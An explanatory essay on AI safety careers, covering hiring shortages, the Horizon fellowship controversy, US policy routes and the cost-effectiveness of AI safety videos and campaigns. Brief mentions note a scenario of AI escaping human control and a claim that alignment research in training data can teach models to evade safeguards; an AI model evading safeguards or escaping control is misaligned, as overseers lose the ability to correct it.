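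Two generalists trying to enter the field, Uladzislau Linnik and Enisa Ismaili, found a more mixed picture. They approached about twenty organisations and based their findings on seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written answer. Most of the organisations worked on fieldbuilding or governance. Nearly everyone said or implied that they usually hired generalists through personal connections, and several had got little from open advertisements. One leader of a small research organisation, however, said hiring was not among its main problems, because a referral had recently filled its operations post. Such referrals can help an employer fill a post without making it any easier for outsiders to get in.

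Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (late April 2026) drew on every document she could find from roughly the previous three years and on five interviews with senior operations professionals. She concluded that experienced people were the scarcest. Employers want people who are both senior and committed to the mission, but mostly find either committed juniors or senior people with other motives. She found only anecdotal evidence about founders. She warned that much of her material came from a few organisations that publish a lot, and that she had been in the field for only four months.

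80,000 Hours reached a similar conclusion from two surveys of hiring managers, one run by its own staff and one by a grantmaker. Organisations found it hardest to hire chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, directors of operations and senior managers of programmes or people.

These sources overlap, as Zurek and 80,000 Hours both repeat the estimate of how many fellows the field trains, and all of them talked to people in the same small network. But they agree that the field is short of experienced managers who already know AI safety, which is a narrower claim than the one in the headlines. They give much less evidence of a shortage of keen graduates willing to organise things.

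### Hard and soft operations

People in the field distinguish "hard" operations, such as finance, law and human resources, from "soft" operations, such as managing programmes or finding and developing staff. Employers can usually hire good professionals from any sector for hard operations, because an accountant, for example, doesn't need a view on when advanced AI will arrive to do the job well.

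A programme manager's job is harder without a background in AI risk. Suppose she has to choose between running a fellowship for undergraduates and a workshop for government officials. The better choice depends on how soon AI will become dangerous, who could do something about it and which kinds of people the field already has. A recruiter needs similar knowledge to tell whether a candidate's past work is impressive.

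80,000 Hours gives three reasons why employers want senior staff to have this knowledge before they arrive. They often have to make decisions on behalf of the existing leaders, who may reason differently from the leaders of an ordinary charity or start-up. Senior staff are also likely to be happier among colleagues who share their concerns. Finally, the knowledge takes time to acquire, and the people who could teach it are busy.

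Operations jobs differ in how much knowledge of AI risk they require. Someone who sets up an IT system needs less than a chief of staff, and in a small organisation almost every operations job requires some. Linnik and Ismaili suspected that employers confuse this knowledge with commitment. A manager who has spent fifteen years running hospitals may care deeply about the risks and still not know the field's vocabulary.

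### Doubts about the shortage

A manager who has spent six months looking for a head of operations will say that operations is the bottleneck. This shows that the post is hard to fill, but not how much work the organisation loses while it is empty. A commenter on Linnik and Ismaili's findings suggested looking at what organisations spend on different roles, which might reveal more than asking managers about their current troubles. Linnik and Ismaili thought the idea worth exploring but doubted that past spending would predict future needs.

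Pay is only a rough guide to whether generalists are scarcer than technical researchers. 80,000 Hours agreed in its operations article that salaries for operations jobs should be higher, and in its 2026 review of fieldbuilding it says the typical technical role still pays more. You would expect employers to bid up pay for the scarcer group, but AI companies also compete for technical researchers, which would keep researchers' pay high even if charities were more desperate for managers.

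Several of the people reporting the shortage also have a stake in the remedy. Kairos and Constellation described it while announcing a training programme for generalists. Linnik and Ismaili had been considering starting a fellowship, and acknowledged that their failure to find a way in had made them more likely to see a gap. Zurek had been through a fieldbuilding fellowship, which had made her enthusiastic about the new programme. But people who run programmes and hire for them are also among the few who see the applications. Kairos also runs a research programme, so it could as easily have argued for expanding that.

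The most serious objection is that employers ask for too much. An employer that gets hundreds of applicants and finds no more than five acceptable may be unwilling to wait for a new hire to learn. Several of Linnik and Ismaili's interviewees thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. One organisation had hired somebody with no background in AI safety to deal with outside institutions, and reported excellent results. A commenter doubted that many people could learn the field so fast without a lot of individual teaching. Another worry was that outsiders who can't follow the strategy couldn't be promoted, which would create an awkward two-tier organisation.

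If an outsider would cut the invented research group's lost time from 20% to 8%, hiring her now gains the equivalent of 0.96 researchers. The ideal candidate would cut it to 5%, which gains a further 0.24 each year. If finding that candidate takes a year, it would take four more years to make up for the lost year. For routine operations, employers should usually hire the outsider and teach her. Some already run reading groups for new staff and send them to conferences. A chief operating officer's mistakes affect the whole organisation, so the gap between the two candidates could be far wider for that role, and the employer may be right to wait.

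Zurek's critics made a similar complaint about fieldbuilders, after she wrote that there were close to no pools of experienced candidates outside the AI safety community. One commenter replied that environmental, labour, religious and civil-rights movements had been building fields for decades, and that the Sierra Club alone had chapters in every American state. Zurek answered that such people exist but are hard to find, because they share no network and their job titles seldom mention fieldbuilding. This explains why a search might fail, but it is also a good reason to hire a recruiter to search more thoroughly.

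### The case for fieldbuilding

Fieldbuilding applies the multiplier argument to growing the whole field. Asya Bergal, whose team at Coefficient Giving gave more than $150 million to this work in 2025, offers a simple version of the argument. Instead of spending a little time on direct work yourself, you could spend it persuading an equally talented friend to make a career of it. If you succeed, you will have nearly doubled what you achieve in your life. The argument depends on how good your own work would have been and on whether people can be persuaded.

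For the second point Bergal relied largely on surveys. In 2023 her team asked 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, 12% named the effective altruism conferences and 11% named the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI.

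This is good evidence that such programmes reach the people who later do the work, but weaker evidence that they cause people to do it. The sample leaves out anyone who attended a university group and lost interest, and a student who joined one because she already worried about AI might have entered the field anyway. The same person can also list a university group, a conference and 80,000 Hours, so three organisations can each claim credit for her career. The funder was also partly assessing its own grants.

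Bergal added individual histories that show how the influence can work. Ryan Kidd took part in the pilot of the MATS training programme while doing a physics PhD. He sent one of its organisers a document on how to improve it, was invited to join the team, and has helped lead MATS since 2022. Rachel Weinberg took a semester off to study AI safety, decided that research didn't interest her, and later founded The Curve, a conference on AI. Bergal chose people whose work she admires, so these cases are weak evidence about the average participant.

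80,000 Hours estimates that BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, has added the equivalent of nearly 100 careers to the field with a staff of seven. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full time in AI safety, and the estimate assumes that the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join. At 1%, the total would be about ten careers, which is still respectable for seven people. But a new entrant may take a job that somebody else would have done, and the field already has more junior researchers than experienced people to supervise them. Another hundred juniors would therefore add less than a hundred careers' worth of work, and good research managers might add more than one career's worth each.

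Bergal went further and argued that many of the people whom large research and policy organisations are now hiring could do more good by founding or helping to shape a leading fieldbuilding organisation, though she had no rigorous way to compare the two. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the research group Redwood, didn't know how many of them had the ability, but thought that those who did should strongly consider it. Ability in research isn't enough, since a competent researcher may be hopeless at persuading strangers or running a workshop. Fieldbuilding experience is also less useful outside AI safety, and 80,000 Hours says it is easier to move from direct work into fieldbuilding than the other way round.

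Some critics worry that new recruits will end up advancing AI instead of making it safer. A few thought it plausible that efforts to interest people in AI risk had done more harm than good by helping to create the companies now racing to build advanced AI. Bergal replied that without those efforts the world would face the same risks with less understanding and less time to prepare. One defender of current programmes gave a hypothetical example in which 10,000 people are advancing AI and 1,000 are working on safety. A programme that sent 500 people to each group would increase the first by 5% and the second by 50%. A contributor from MATS said that its alumni in safety jobs outnumber those advancing AI by eight to one. These figures are reassuring only if additional safety researchers make AI safer, which some of the critics also doubt.

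Others think it's too late to train beginners. One commenter, who expected extremely capable AI in 2028, guessed that half of those starting out in the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research. Bergal replied that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of becoming involved. The objection may also apply less to training managers and organisers, since Kairos and Constellation think it plausible that AI will take over safety research sooner than most other kinds of work.

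### The Generator Residency

In April, Kairos and Constellation announced the Generator Residency, a programme for 15 to 30 generalists. They scheduled it to run at Constellation from 15 June to 28 August 2026. Residents were to spend a few weeks meeting people and writing proposals, then carry out a project with a budget and advice from experienced generalists. The suggested projects included a conference, a recruiting service shared by two or three small organisations, and a fund to pay for independent researchers' computing. Some residents could continue for another three months.

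The design helps beginners whom employers are reluctant to trust with their events, because they can point to one they have already run. It does less about the shortage of experienced managers, since even a talented graduate can't gain ten years of judgement in three months.

Kairos and Constellation hoped to place most of the residents who wanted jobs in full-time roles at impactful organisations within twelve months of the residency ending, so their success against that goal can be judged in August 2027. Even a high placement rate would not show how many residents would have found such jobs anyway. Following up the applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a much better idea.

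## What is the case for working in policy and government?

A government can require every company under its jurisdiction to run a test for dangerous AI models and can punish those that refuse, whereas a research group that designs a good test can't make anyone use it. This power matters most when companies are racing one another. A company that holds back a model for a week may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so none wants to slow down first, as Rodriguez explained in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. In 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

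The US federal government will probably be the world's most consequential AI regulator, according to 80,000 Hours' 2026 career review, *AI policy in the US government*. The government has jurisdiction over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and over important parts of the chip supply chain. Although it can't legislate for Chinese developers, it can restrict the chips they buy.

### How much one official can do

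Few people in government know much about AI. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, reports in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that less than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government. It also quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. Elected officials must cover every subject, so they rely on specialists to tell them what matters and what to do about it. A fairly junior adviser whom a senator trusts can therefore affect the wording of a bill.

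80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023) estimated this influence by dividing the discretionary federal budget by the number of officials at each level. It got $425 million a year for each of about 4,000 political appointees and $700,000 for the average federal employee. The article's budget figure of $1.2 trillion would give only $300 million per appointee, so either the published results are about 40% too high or the stated budget is too low. 80,000 Hours offered the results only as a rough upper bound, because the method counts the same dollar once for the appointee and again for everyone below. Some of the most important decisions about AI, such as which chips a company may export, also involve very little spending.

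Officials told 80,000 Hours that they had seldom caused something remarkably good to happen, and had more often stopped a policy that would have done unintended harm. If that is typical, an adviser can be useful without a grand plan, though outsiders will find it very hard to check what she prevented.

80,000 Hours thought there was room for hundreds of people. It wanted at least 20 senior officials who understood advanced AI, and guessed that a typical entrant had a 10% chance of reaching a senior post, so about 200 people would have to start (20 ÷ 0.1). With a 5% chance, 400 people would have to start, and with a 20% chance, 100 would.

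Replaceability is less of a worry in government than at a charity full of effective altruists. If a Senate office doesn't hire you, it will hire somebody else, but that person may have no interest in AI risk and would do little about it in any job. In the earlier formula, *b* and *r* are then both small, so you keep most of *a*. This assumes that your concern about AI makes you better at the job than a talented official without it, and 80,000 Hours admitted it didn't know how far this was true.

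80,000 Hours also expected most people on this path to have little impact. To have a large impact, you have to be in the right office when it makes an important decision, and know what to recommend. The problem must also be solvable, but hard enough that your help makes a difference. It recommended the career because the rare successes could be enormous.

The 2026 review puts more weight on carrying out laws than on inventing them, using the opioid crisis as its example. Voters wanted action, and Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but these dealt mainly with prescriptions when illegally made fentanyl was already driving the increase in deaths. Deaths kept rising through 2022. AI will probably change faster than the drug trade, so a law that looks sensible when it passes will need capable officials to keep it useful.

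### The routes

The table draws on the review and on 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from November 2025.

| Route | What it demands | How soon it can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional staff | Few formal credentials, but loyalty to one party, low starting pay and weeks of 60 hours or more | 2–3 years from intern to influential post, for strong performers |
| Federal agencies | Usually citizenship, often a security clearance, and patience with slow hiring | A long time from the bottom, much less for experts who enter at a senior level |
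| White House | A strong record or good connections, and often an elite degree | At once, but usually after years in other jobs |
| State government | Very long hours while the legislature sits | Early, because staffs are small |
| Think tanks | Research, clear writing and the trust of officials | Unpredictable |
| Fellowships | Relevant expertise, and for many an advanced degree | During the placement |
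| Election campaigns | Public support for a candidate | After the candidate wins |

In Congress, most staff work for a single member and cover many subjects. Committee staff specialise and do more of the drafting, so 80,000 Hours rates their jobs as more influential and harder to get. Interns mostly answer phones. In the agencies, political appointees set the direction and leave with the administration, while career civil servants stay. 80,000 Hours advises against starting at the bottom of the civil service, because promotion takes too long.

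Partisanship can close off jobs years later. For many posts, donating to a candidate may be enough to tie someone to one party, so a person who hopes to work in government has reason to hesitate before following the advice that small donors should fund campaigns. People who aren't US citizens have fewer choices, though many think tanks will hire them.

Fellowships let people with technical knowledge avoid much of the ordinary hiring process. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022, trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and places them in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years, according to Effective Altruism's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. TechCongress funds technologists to work in Congress. A 1970 federal law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows who work in government.

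### If there is little time

The case for each route depends on when governments will make the important decisions. Somebody who expects them in the 2040s has time for a doctorate and gradual promotion. If the decisions will come within three to five years, 80,000 Hours suggests fellowships, congressional jobs and short or part-time master's degrees. A student who starts a three-year law degree in autumn 2027 won't graduate until 2030. 80,000 Hours still thinks most people should spend some time building skills and contacts, unless they are confident that AGI will arrive by 2027 or so. It also says that people usually overestimate how long they need to become useful.

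At the end of November 2026, Rodriguez argued that the point of no return could come within 12 to 18 months. On that view, the best candidates are people who already know how government works. 80,000 Hours sees especially good openings for them, even if they have no experience with AI. A think tank researcher whom officials already trust is also well placed. A beginner would probably do more on a state legislator's staff than in a junior role at a federal department.

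The new Congress makes this more pressing. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November's elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and the president can veto whatever passes. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thought an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes but would struggle to reach the 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House needed to override a veto. To override one, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. On these numbers, an adviser whom a wavering Republican trusts could matter more than another Democratic one, despite 80,000 Hours' rule of thumb that staff of the majority party have more influence.

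### What the careers have produced

The best figures measure job placements. Horizon claims, in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy or government. In an earlier evaluation, when Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows, Founders Pledge found that everyone who had finished was still in such work. The fellows it interviewed all said that Horizon had affected their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on their careers. Neither figure comes with a comparison group, which matters because people who apply for a policy fellowship already want to work in policy. Getting a job in government also doesn't by itself reduce AI risk.

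Connecting these people to laws is much harder. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office had hosted a Horizon fellow, but it didn't answer when the Washington Examiner asked, for *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Jason Matheny, who runs the think tank RAND, told colleagues in October 2023 that its analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming executive action. He was well placed to know, but he also had an interest in believing that RAND's work was influential.

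The clearest successes are in state government. California now protects whistleblowers at leading AI companies and requires large developers to report safety incidents and publish their plans for avoiding catastrophes. New York's RAISE Act also requires openness from developers. Alex Bores wrote it as a member of the state assembly, which shows how much a single legislator can do, though few people can win a seat.

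Congress had done much less. In June 2026 Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported no federal wins so far on the safety of the most advanced models, and that autumn The Nation's *How Congress Is Cashing In on the AI Boom* still said Congress had failed to regulate AI. Supporters of policy careers reply that laws come in bursts. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act six weeks after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1970, six years after the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer. People who are already known and trusted when such a moment comes can have a huge effect, as some biosecurity specialists did during COVID-19. This is a good reason to prepare, but the examples all come from issues that did get such a moment, and they leave out experts who prepared for decades and were never needed.

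### What employers need now

There is very little public information about which policy jobs are hardest to fill. Sam Clarke surveyed hiring needs in AI governance in 2023, before California and New York passed their laws, so his survey is now mainly of historical interest. 80,000 Hours' early claim of a shortage relied on what senior officials and company staff told it and on complaints from conference speakers.

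Caleb Watney, Coefficient Giving's head of public policy, thinks the main constraint will be people rather than money. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, he says he wants grantmakers and founders who can build new institutions. He was recruiting for his own team when he wrote it, and he gave no figures on applicants.

Job advertisements show that some employers want senior people who understand how laws work in practice. In summer 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a post for a director who would recruit public servants to carry out AI safety laws. It also advertised a job leading a team on federal AI policy at the Office of Management and Budget, for $169,279 a year. The advertisements don't show how many good candidates applied, or whether a recent graduate could find a policy job. To find out, somebody would have to ask employers across Congress, the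 agencies and the think tanks the same questions, and publish the answers.

### The funded fellows

In October 2023 Politico published the best-known attack on this strategy. Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding, through Horizon, more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, which was planning a licensing system for AI, had come straight from OpenAI.

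Critics made three complaints. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying through Horizon hid where the fellows came from. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest, because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million. The computer scientists Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and other harms AI was already causing.

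Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their views on AI risk or send fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Several of the senators' offices said that fellows worked under supervision or that the senator made the decisions.

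The charge of secrecy is only partly fair. Horizon listed its fellows on its website, and Open Philanthropy had a public page about the programme. But a voter who read about Blumenthal's plans would not have known who paid his adviser. Zwetsloot also declined to say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also wrote that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Naming the main funders in every fellow's official biography would answer most of this complaint and take almost no effort.

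The conflict of interest is harder to remove by disclosure. Raji thought a licensing system would entrench the few companies able to comply with it. Open Philanthropy answered that rules for the largest models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic most and leave smaller developers alone. One of Anthropic's founders had publicly opposed licensing that June, which is some evidence that the fellows were not there to serve the company.

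The defence also creates a problem for effective altruists. If Horizon has no policy aims and the host office decides what each fellow does, a donor can't count on the fellowships to reduce AI risk. But if fellows steer policy towards the donor's concerns, the critics have a point. The best answer is that officials who understand the technology will make fewer mistakes of every kind, including too much regulation. Someone who takes a fellowship on that basis should be willing to help an employer who disagrees with her about the risks.

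By 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner, and some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI. This supports Zwetsloot's account, but the charge has grown. In autumn 2026 *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the conservative student newspaper The Stanford Review, described a premeditated campaign behind that summer's calls to slow AI down. Much of its evidence consists of past employers, shared donors and accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum. These show that many of the people know one another and share funders, which is worth knowing, but they don't show that anyone planned the campaign.

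### Backlash and bad rules

Political success in regulating AI can attract well-funded opponents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), by February 2026 the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others had put $50 million into Leading the Future, a group that supports candidates who favour lighter regulation. Safety advocates had started a rival group, Public First, and hoped to raise the same amount, including $20 million from Anthropic. When Bores ran for Congress that summer, Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, according to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*. Candidates considering a similar law now know that they may face similar spending.

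Watney worries more about what he calls counterpolarization. If one party becomes identified with AI safety, the other may oppose the cause in response and later close any agencies the first set up. An adviser who gets a bill passed with only one party's votes could leave the cause worse off after the next election.

A rule can also do harm, by blocking a valuable technology or by persuading the public that the risks are under control when they aren't. 80,000 Hours warns that reversing a bad policy is much harder than correcting a bad report from a think tank. Suppose a rule does 100 units of good if it works and 100 units of harm if it backfires. An adviser who backs the right rule 90% of the time adds 80 units on average for each rule she gets passed, and one who is right 60% of the time adds 20. One who is right 40% of the time subtracts 20, so she does more harm the more influence she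 has.

Even specialists disagree about which rules are right. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would require leading AI developers to undergo regular outside audits and stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Some safety advocates thought this was a good trade because the federal government would start building the expertise it needs, and waiting for a better bill could take too long. Others didn't want to give up state regulation, because only the states had passed anything. Both sides wanted safer AI, so a staffer with the same goal would still have had to choose between them.

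Technical advice can also go out of date. Watney recalls that two or three years ago the consensus in AI safety was to include alignment research in models' training data, so that the models would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is that this research should be left out, because it can teach models to evade safeguards. A law requiring the earlier practice would now be doing harm.

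Watney therefore favours policies that would help under many different forecasts. He would fully fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, at about $84 million a year, and prepare detailed proposals for Congress to use in a crisis. These aims are more modest than writing a law that prevents an AI catastrophe, but newcomers can do useful work on them before they know what such a law should be.

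## What is the case for communications and public campaigning?

An adviser who wants Congress to require tests of AI models will make more progress if voters are asking for those tests. Effective altruists still spent years avoiding publicity because they feared that journalists would distort their ideas and that talk of powerful AI would encourage people to build it.

### The reasons for keeping quiet

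In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (2017), Kerry Vaughan explained why the Centre for Effective Altruism distrusted the mass media. Fidelity is how much of an idea survives when one person passes it to another. It tends to be high in settings like a long conversation, where people can discuss many ideas, go into depth, find out what the listener has misunderstood, and change their minds. A political argument on Twitter offers none of these conditions.

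Vaughan's main example was earning to give, which newspapers had reduced to a slogan about Wall Street. Vaughan thought such articles might even shrink the movement in the long run, since someone who first meets an idea as a caricature may dismiss it. Vaughan was drawing on Cotton-Barratt's model in *How valuable is movement growth?*, which tracks how much people know about a movement and how favourably they regard it.

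Suppose an article wins over 200 readers but puts off 2,000 others who would have joined after a proper conversation. This is a net loss only if the movement would otherwise have had that conversation with more than 200 of the 2,000. A small movement that can't talk to many people therefore has less to lose from a crude article than the model suggests. Student groups still took the warning seriously. In *Harvard EA's 2018–19 Vision*, an organiser wanted to move away from introductory events, partly because they might be "low fidelity".

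Early advocates also feared that political attention to AI might start a race to build superintelligence, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 article in Transformer. They had some reason to think so, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. But the harm in that case came from a few rich and technically minded readers, the kind of people advocates kept courting under the quiet strategy.

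### What changed after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within months the large technology companies were openly competing to build better models, so keeping quiet about AI could no longer prevent a race. Anyone who had used a chatbot also needed less persuading that AI might matter.

The message had also become simpler. A voter can usefully demand that companies test their models without knowing how the tests work, whereas a graduate choosing a career needs the whole argument about replaceability. Other people were also already talking to the public. Transformer argues that the field's habit of working behind the scenes left room for industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals. It cites a survey from about 2024 in which 17 prominent AI safety experts named the community's biggest mistakes. Their main complaints were that it argued too theoretically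 and was too insular.

Career advice changed more slowly, but by 2025 80,000 Hours listed communicating the risks among its priorities. It now says that most material on AI safety is written by insiders for other insiders, and that demand is growing for people who can explain the subject to everyone else. That demand doesn't guarantee a salary, and several of the best-known video makers lived on their savings at first.

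### Journalism and video

The Tarbell fellowship trains journalists to cover AI and places them in newsrooms. The case for this work is that reporters can uncover things companies would rather not publish, and that officials and the companies' own staff read their reporting. For example, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026, it gave each a different reason. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the firings had resulted from a leak investigation.

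A journalist's counterfactual impact varies enormously from story to story. Another report on a widely covered product launch adds almost nothing, but when a reporter obtains a document that nobody else has, the public may learn what it contains only because of that reporter. Reporters also have to be willing to embarrass AI safety groups, including any that share a funder with the fellowship. Someone who would find that difficult is probably better suited to advocacy.

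AI in Context, the YouTube channel that 80,000 Hours runs, became known for a video about AI 2027, a scenario in which AI escapes human control within a few years. In *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, the organisation suggested that a general explanation of existential risk might work only on viewers who already trusted the channel. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a story full of specific predictions requires more trust from viewers than an argument that states its assumptions. Both may be right, since a story is easier to watch but also easier to mock once the dates have passed.

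The video cost about $126,000, of which about $75,000 was staff time. It was a great success, but a single hit is weak evidence of a channel's usual results, and one of the video's makers warned against expecting the next one to do as well.

### Two hours of attention for a dollar

In September 2025 Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch tried to compare channels in the way that GiveWell compares charities. Chen's organisation, Manifund, is a funding platform that had already supported AI safety videos and was considering more. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, estimated each channel's quality-adjusted viewer minutes and divided them by its cost:

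quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*

*Qa* is a rating of the audience, where a person picked at random from the world counts as 1 and an audience of only the US president might count as a billion. *Qf* measures how well a video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, one of the earliest AI safety YouTubers. *Qm* ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the evaluator most wants viewers to hear.

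Suppose 100,000 people each watch a third of a 15-minute video, for a total of 500,000 viewer minutes. If *Qa* is 4, *Qf* is 0.5 and *Qm* is 0.75, the adjusted total is 750,000. If the video cost $5,000, that is 150 adjusted minutes per dollar.

Abramovitch used the creators' own records where he had them and otherwise assumed viewers watched a third of each video. He counted unpaid work as a cost and subtracted advertising income. Good channels came out at 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, which both earn money from their videos, were near the top. He and Chen compared this with other ways of buying attention.

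| Way of buying attention | Minutes per dollar | Adjusted for quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Good AI safety channels | 150–300 | Yes |
| Paying people the average world wage to watch | 10 | No |
| Promoting existing videos on YouTube | 8 | No |
| A Super Bowl advertisement | 24 | Yes, for a richer audience |

The comparison overstates the channels' advantage because two of the other figures are unadjusted. But tripling the figure for promoted videos, as the study does for the Super Bowl, raises it only to 24. The figures for the alternatives also exclude the cost of making a video, so the channels probably still have an advantage over advertising.

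Rankings of individual channels are much less reliable, as the comments under *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* on the Effective Altruism Forum show. Miles pointed out that the study had left out his videos for the channel Computerphile, and that including them would roughly quadruple his viewing time. Michaël Trazzi, who posts short clips on TikTok, found from his records that they produced 160 minutes of viewing per dollar, not the study's 18, even at the cost Abramovitch had assigned. Abramovitch had also set the clips' overall quality at 0.1, while Trazzi set it at about 1. With the corrected viewing time, the clips yield either 16 or 160 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, depending on whose judgement you use.

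Another weakness of the audience ratings is the choice of respondents. Abramovitch rated Miles's audience at 12, largely because about 50 people he asked all named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. But he had found most of these people at a San Francisco community space and a local social event, and he acknowledged the bias. A survey of people who already follow AI safety will favour whoever reached them first, and it leaves out viewers who watched Miles and went on to do something else.

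### What viewers do next

One commenter objected that counting minutes watched is like counting the bed nets a charity hands out without checking whether anyone avoids malaria. Another, Michael Dickens, argued that a viewer's first minute on a subject matters far more than the hundredth. When he counted views per dollar instead, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, and AI in Context was second with 36.

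Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had last acted on a one-minute video. Drew Spartz, who makes AI Species, added that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less per view for short videos than for long ones. This price difference is decent evidence that short videos sell fewer products, but weaker evidence about whether they make people worry about AI.

In *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, Trazzi proposed counting the actions viewers take. The small channel Siliconversations had made a video solely to get viewers to email their representatives using a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. It led to over 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or at least one email per 40 views. A much more ambitious video that ControlAI made with Rational Animations got 1.4 million views but far fewer emails, less than one per 700 views.

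But an email that takes 17 seconds to send, as the video advertised, may not impress a politician. 80,000 Hours warns that form letters count for much less than personal ones. Trazzi also recognised that counting only immediate actions would undervalue a video that starts someone on a career change lasting years.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles in newspapers and magazines, has measured whether its material changes beliefs. Its founder reported that, on average, 22% of the people it surveyed changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk after seeing the material, and that the change persisted. From this he estimated that the group had changed 1.8 million people's minds. The survey result is encouraging, but the total relies mostly on circulation figures, which he thought might be too high. Many people who buy a newspaper never read a given article, and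 those who do may give it less attention than someone answering a survey.

Despite these problems, Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* uses the figures to justify a three-month programme for twenty newcomers, saying that a dollar buys about two hours of attention. That average comes from established channels and leaves out those that failed. Twenty beginners will probably do much worse on average, although one big success could make up for the rest. Someone considering this career can test their fit by making a few videos before leaving a job.

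### Projects for millions of people

Almost anyone can campaign by writing letters, even though few people can become journalists or YouTubers. Wiblin's 80,000 Hours post *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (25 November 2026) listed seven projects for people who can't change jobs. He recommended talking candidly to friends and colleagues, posting one's views online, contacting elected representatives and correcting false claims in viral posts.

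He argues that people already agree with him but don't care enough. Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, yet few of them rank it among their top concerns. He thinks stopping a race to superintelligence would not be very hard if the US government made it a top priority. Only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines that come from a handful of factories and sit in buildings at known locations.

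Marius Hobbhahn took a gloomier view in a passage that inspired the post *How can average people contribute to AI safety?*. He thought that almost everyone outside the AI companies, the government and the military was powerless. The two positions are fairly close, because a hundred million citizens have power together even though each has almost none alone. They differ on whether that many people can act together before the important decisions are over. If Rodriguez is right that those decisions could be over within 12 to 18 months, a campaign that takes a decade to build will be too late.

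Writing to a representative is the easiest of these projects to defend. Wiblin cites surveys in which over 90% of congressional staff said a visit or a personal email from a constituent would help sway an undecided member. Staff have a reason to say they listen to voters, so the true effect is probably smaller. But a letter takes only an evening to write, and offices hear from almost nobody on most issues, though later letters to the same office will add less than early ones.

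PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, and Stop the AI Race has a similar aim. Stop the AI Race's protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer. One demand was that company heads commit to pausing if everyone else does too. The condition is a sensible response to companies' fear of being the first to slow down, but it makes the demand harder to fit into a slogan.

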